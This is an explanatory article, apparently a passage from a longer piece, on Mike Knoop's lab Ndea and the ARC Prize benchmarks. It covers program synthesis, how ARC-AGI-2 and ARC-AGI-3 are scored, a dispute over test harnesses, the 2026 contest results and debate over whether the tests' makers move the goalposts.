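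It works best when something can check the answer, though. An ARC puzzle comes with examples that a program can use to test a proposed rule. An agent about to send an email has no such check, so Knoop's customers could not count on the same improvement.

Knoop was right that cheaper reasoning would not reduce the demand for computing power, which continued to grow. His prediction that customers would end up paying to produce training data is harder to judge. A reasoning model's checked answers can be used to train the next model, so he thought the company with the most paying users might keep increasing its lead. He expected this kind of training to eventually overtake training on human writing, but developers publish too little about their data for outsiders to tell whether this has happened.

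### Ndea's bet on guided search

Knoop and Chollet had announced Ndea on January 15, 2025, two weeks before the R1 analysis came out. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Knoop stepped down as Zapier's head of AI but stayed on its board. Ndea sounds like "idea" with an "n" in front, and Y Combinator's *Ndea* traces the name to the Greek words *ennoia*, intuitive understanding, and *dianoia*, logical reasoning. The founders wanted to build AGI and use it to speed up science. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*, Chollet said they had "a small but real chance" of creating AI that learns as efficiently as people.

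They planned to combine neural networks with program synthesis, which searches for a short program that reproduces the given examples. Suppose a system has a library of 20 grid operations, such as rotating, mirroring, cropping and recoloring. In a new puzzle, a red shape in each input appears in the output as a blue mirror image. A two-step program solves the puzzle by mirroring the grid and then changing red to blue.

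An unguided search has to consider 20 × 20, or 400, two-step programs, which a computer can do almost instantly. But each extra step multiplies the number of programs by 20, so there are 3.2 million with five steps and about 10 trillion with ten. Because of this exponential growth, a faster computer can only search programs a step or two longer.

A neural network trained on many solved puzzles can narrow the choices by estimating from the examples how likely each operation is to be useful. Here the shape has kept its size but changed color and direction, so recoloring, mirroring and rotating should score high and cropping should score low. If four operations look plausible at each step, only 16 two-step programs remain. The system runs each one on the examples and keeps any that gets every cell right.

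With four choices per step, a ten-step search shrinks from 10 trillion programs to about a million. The number still grows exponentially with program length, so guidance alone will not find very long programs. Chollet's solution, as The Decoder described it in a later article, is a growing library in which the system saves each useful combination of operations as a single new operation. A program that once took ten steps might then take three.

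The idea of using a neural network to guide a program search is older than Ndea. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of the field, describes DeepCoder, a 2017 system whose network predicted which functions a program would need so that the search could try those first. This made the search about ten times faster. Newer systems can also guide the search as it runs. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (2025), the system runs each step of a program, and a network compares the resulting grid with the target before suggesting the next step. The search skips any suggestion with a probability of 1 percent or less.

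The founders expected this approach to generalize better because a program is exact. A neural network learns by fitting a curve through its training data, so it needs many examples and becomes unreliable on inputs unlike them. The program "mirror the grid, then change red to blue" works on a grid of any size, even if all the examples were small. A few examples are often enough to find such a program, because nearly every wrong program fails on at least one example.

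But the network still learns from past puzzles, and if it gives a necessary operation a very low probability, the search may never try it. This is most likely with unfamiliar problems, which Knoop and Chollet care about most. Chollet argued that the network needs to be only roughly right, since the search checks every program exactly. *Narcissus* (2026) offers some evidence for this. A language model's own programs solved about 13 percent of one set of tasks. A search guided by those programs solved about three times as many, because even the wrong ones contained useful pieces.

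In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how well search could do without a neural network. Their system solved 13.3 percent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the original test, at a cost of less than a hundredth of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.5 percent on the contest leaderboard, better than either system did alone. This supports mixing the two approaches, but the systems worked side by side, so it does not show that a network can guide a search well.

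If Knoop was right that a small model and a short program could beat ARC-AGI-1, a small lab could find the missing idea. Ndea has stayed small, and the startup accelerator Y Combinator lists it in its Winter 2026 group with a team of 15.

Much of what Ndea has made public concerns the wider field. Its podcast, *Abstract Synthesis*, features interviews with people who work on program synthesis. In one episode, Céline Hocquette, who works at Ndea, discusses breaking a program into smaller parts that are easier to learn. Another covers DreamCoder, an earlier system that builds up a library of reusable pieces much as Chollet proposes. The episodes explain the reasoning behind Ndea's approach but don't test whether it works.

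At its launch, Ndea said that every leading AI lab was beginning to explore program synthesis, but that most saw it as a minor ingredient. By October 2026, ARC Prize was claiming in its introduction to a research summit that the most advanced systems were "increasingly neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic". Knoop and Chollet founded both organizations, so the claim is hardly independent support for Ndea's approach. If it is true, their general direction was good, but Ndea now has much larger competitors working on similar ideas.

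## Harder tests and their defeat, March 2025 to December 2026

Ndea is working on a system that learns as efficiently as people do, and ARC Prize builds tests to show whether anyone has one. Knoop and Chollet turned ARC Prize into a non-profit foundation in January 2025, with Kamradt as president and all three on the board. Over the next two years the foundation released two harder tests, and AI systems beat both much faster than they had beaten the original.

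### How Knoop wants to measure progress

Knoop set out his approach in December 2025 in the ARC Prize post *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (2025). He thinks a useful test consists of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, because such tasks point to something AI still lacks. When AI catches up, the designers should study how it did so and build a new test around whatever weakness remains. The process ends when nobody can find more such tasks. Knoop took that end point from Chollet, who had written a year earlier that AGI will have arrived when creating such tasks becomes "simply impossible".

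The test puzzles also have to stay hidden, since a developer who can see them can train on them.

Finally, a score means little without its cost. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's accuracy against its cost per task, because reasoning models can raise their accuracy by spending more, as o3 did. ARC Prize reported in a June 2025 post that combining techniques such as sampling many answers and voting on them raised accuracy but made systems far less efficient. The same tradeoff appeared when the startup Poetiq wrapped Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a program that repeatedly checked and revised its answers. The model's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31 to 54 percent, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

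### ARC-AGI-2 and the trouble with hidden puzzles

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the colored grids but used rules that take more steps to work out. Some puzzles apply several rules in sequence, and others contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. The foundation tried the puzzles on more than 400 people without special training and kept those that at least two people could solve within two attempts. It reports that people need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

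The first models to take the test scored close to zero. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 9.9 percent, behind Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 16 percent, according to TBPN Digest's *GPT-5 launch day breakdown* (2025).

NVARC, a team at Nvidia, won the 2025 contest with a score of 24.03 percent, at about $0.20 a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC built on a leading 2024 entry, which trained itself on each new puzzle, and added a lot of artificial training data. No team came near the 85 percent needed for the grand prize.

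Some of the prize-winning papers described much smaller systems. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters, drafts an answer and improves it up to 16 times. It solved 45 percent of ARC-AGI-1 but only 8 percent of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and no training before it is given a puzzle, yet it solved 20 percent of ARC-AGI-1. These results fit Knoop's 2024 guess that a solution could be small, although neither system scored well on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

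In November, Gemini 3 made the biggest jump of the year. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* gives scores of 31.1 percent for the Pro version and 45.1 percent for Deep Think, which reasons for longer. OpenAI's best model at the time scored 17.6 percent. Knoop said the "efficiency frontier" was approaching humans.

But the result also confused him. TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop on Gemini 3's ARC-AGI results* (2025), a summary of an interview he gave that day, reports that he had expected any system able to solve half of ARC-AGI-2 to solve all of ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 3 still failed dozens of the older puzzles, making mistakes that people notice quickly. AI systems sometimes stated the correct rule and then failed to follow it. Knoop suspected that they reason well only in areas where the underlying model has broad knowledge and answers could be checked during training.

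He also noticed that the failed puzzles tended to have large grids. That fits a simpler explanation mentioned in The Algorithmic Bridge, that the puzzles may partly measure how much information a model can keep track of at once.

Knoop rejected the idea that Google had tuned Gemini 3 to the new test, since a team willing to do that would have tuned it to the old one too. Less than three weeks later, he described a subtler problem. ARC's files store colors as numbers, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors. Yet Deep Think's reasoning identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC assigns to those numbers. The model's training data must have included a good deal of ARC material.

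Hiding the test puzzles does not fully solve this. If they closely resemble the public ones, a model that has practiced on enough similar puzzles needs to adapt very little. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could provide this practice on purpose. The developer would have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. Knoop wrote that he believed something like this was happening, "either incidentally or intentionally", and that he could not tell how much it helped.

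Scores continued to climb. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports 84.6 percent for an upgraded version, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2 percent in June 2026. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about 15 months against commercial models. When it launched, Knoop had put the median estimate at 24 months.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has at most seven actions, including clicking on a cell and undoing a move. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The foundation tells a model that it is playing a game and should try to win, but doesn't explain the rules or what counts as winning.

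The games test four abilities. The player has to explore by trying actions, build a model of the rules from the results, set a goal by working out what counts as winning, and plan and carry out a way to reach it, changing course when something unexpected happens. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

The foundation set up its own studio to make the games and tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each one, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. To deal with the problem Knoop had described, the foundation published 25 of the easier games and held back 110, which it made harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

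The score depends on how many actions a system needs the first time it plays:

> level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)², with the ratio capped at 1.15

The human figure is roughly the median among the people who finished the level. If that figure is 12 actions and the system takes 16, the ratio is 0.75. Its square is about 0.56, so the system scores 56 percent on that level. If the system took 24 actions, it would score 25 percent. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for trial and error, and the cap stops one lucky shortcut from distorting the average.

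Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the game's score, the second for 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. If the 56 percent came on the fourth level, it would add 15 percentage points to the game's score. The final result is the average over all the games.

These choices make the percentages easy to misread. A system that finished the first level of every game as efficiently as people do, and then got stuck, would score under 7 percent. Most people would not score 100 percent either. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that a few of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

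The score also leaves out everything a system does between actions, so the system can think for any length of time before each move without losing points.

At launch the best commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. A few weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7.

### The harness dispute

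In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, far more than any earlier model. The company's researchers still found the score strangely low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They blamed the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test.

The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

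OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products. The model kept its reasoning from one move to the next and summarized the record when it grew too long (compaction). Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

The foundation kept the harness simple so that it could compare all models under the same conditions and measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who set it up. *ARC-AGI-3* illustrates the danger with a harness built by researchers at Duke University, which let a model search its own history by writing code. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 percent on a version of one game, but on another game that the researchers had not seen, the model scored zero with or without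 it. The foundation argued that a real AGI would not need help designed for a particular kind of task.

That argument is strong against harnesses designed for particular games but weak against OpenAI's two settings. The settings contain no advice about games, customers already use them for other work, and the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. OpenAI's experiment was weaker for using only the public games, which are easier and which anyone can practice on.

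By September the foundation was publishing two scores, including one on its hidden games with what it calls a provider adapter, which keeps a model's reasoning between moves and allows compaction. The standard harness still lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Kamradt reported the first major result in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures for two later models.

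| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

These results largely support OpenAI's complaint, because the improvement persisted on games that the models' developers had not published or designed. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies, because nobody outside a company can inspect the reasoning that its adapter carries forward. It also changes the ranking, with Claude Fable 5.2 leading at 81.2 percent, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

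GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. Kamradt observed that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking what was happening. This resembles the mixture of intuition and exact programs that Knoop and Chollet had recommended, although a commercial language model did it by itself. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much practice Astra had on similar games.

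The best score rose from 0.5 to 99.9 percent in less than six months. In December 2025, Knoop had written that he thought ARC-AGI-3 would require new ideas.

### When more thinking costs less

On the earlier tests, a model that reasoned for longer usually scored higher and cost more. Plotted with cost along the bottom, its results rose to the right and then leveled off. On ARC-AGI-3 the line can bend backwards. These are GPT-6 Astra's results on the standard harness at four levels of reasoning effort:

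| Reasoning effort | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

At maximum effort, Astra scored 24 points higher than at medium effort and cost a little over half as much. Every action in a game requires another call to the model, which reads the latest grid and its notes again. A model that thinks harder before each move wastes fewer moves, and this saves more than the extra thinking costs. With the provider adapter, the cost also fell as effort increased, but the scores were already so high that they barely changed. Extra effort should not reduce the cost of a static puzzle, where there are no later moves to save.

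Action efficiency is different from efficiency in money or computing power. The 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each. The foundation paid its testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to around $20 a game. Astra needed fewer moves than a typical person but cost about 17 times as much. Knoop's insistence on showing cost is useful here because, from the headline score alone, the efficiency gap would seem to have closed.

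### The 2026 contest

Open systems running on modest hardware also improved a lot. The foundation announced the results of its 2026 contest on December 4. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25 percent. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The research company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent, but the $700,000 grand prize for that test remains unclaimed.

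Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one of the leading systems. It runs on a freely available Chinese language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the contest's hardware. For ARC-AGI-2 it works roughly like this:

1. Several copies of the model start on the same puzzle independently, each in its own workspace.
2. Each copy guesses a rule and writes a program that applies it.
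3. It runs the program on the examples and tries another rule if any output is wrong.
4. A further step, the refiner, inspects the solutions and revises the proposed answers.

For ARC-AGI-3, the system tests its guesses about a game with short bursts of actions. It then saves the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the model runs out of room for its earlier conversation. The system learns only through these notes and its current conversation, whereas the winning systems of 2024 and 2025 adjusted their parameters during the test.

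The system scored 87.22 percent on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on the one for ARC-AGI-3. These are separate from the final private scores. Frieder attributes the public results to many design and training choices working together, with no single decisive one.

Tufa Labs had taken a similar route. In 2025 it won a trial contest on ARC-AGI-3 with a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. ARC Prize reports that by mid-2026 Tufa had switched to a language model that wrote its own code, and had found that hand-designed tools made the results worse. The Duke approach to searching a model's history, which the foundation had used as a warning about harnesses, won first place in the paper contest.

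In December 2025 Knoop wrote that engineering was the main obstacle to higher accuracy on the grid puzzles, while efficiency still needed "science and ideas". His claim about accuracy held up very well. His claim about efficiency looks less secure, because scores rose from 24 to 91 percent in a year even though entries had to be cheap to run. But the limits on running entries didn't cover earlier training, a flaw Knoop had acknowledged in 2024. Another 2026 entry may be a better sign of efficient learning, since it scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 with only 76 million parameters and didn't start from a language model.

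### Is ARC Prize moving the goalposts?

Critics complain that whenever AI beats an ARC test, the test's makers produce another one and say that AGI has not arrived. If the makers can always do this, no result could prove them wrong.

Knoop answered the charge of moving the goalposts in his December 2025 post, though he did not use the word "goalposts". He asked whether the year's progress amounted to AGI, replied "Not yet", and said that making new tests had always been the plan. His defense is reasonable because Chollet had stated the end point a year earlier, before either of the harder tests came out, and the definition of AGI behind them has not changed. Beating a test can show that AI has progressed without showing that no gap remains.

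It is hard to tell when the search for new tasks has failed, because neither man has said how long designers must look or how large a gap has to be to count. The designers also choose tasks partly because AI fails them. Knoop said in the Gemini 3 interview that some candidate puzzles for ARC-AGI-2 had been too easy for AI and did not make the final test. A low score at launch therefore partly reflects how the designers picked the tasks, and how quickly the score rises afterwards is more informative.

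The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in early 2027. According to Faisal, the test will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. The foundation accepts that AI can now work through open mathematical problems once someone has stated them precisely, and cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. But most people also find it hard to invent something new. Unless the foundation finds kinds of invention that ordinary people manage easily, a low AI score on ARC-AGI-4 would not meet Knoop's standard for showing that AGI has not been achieved.
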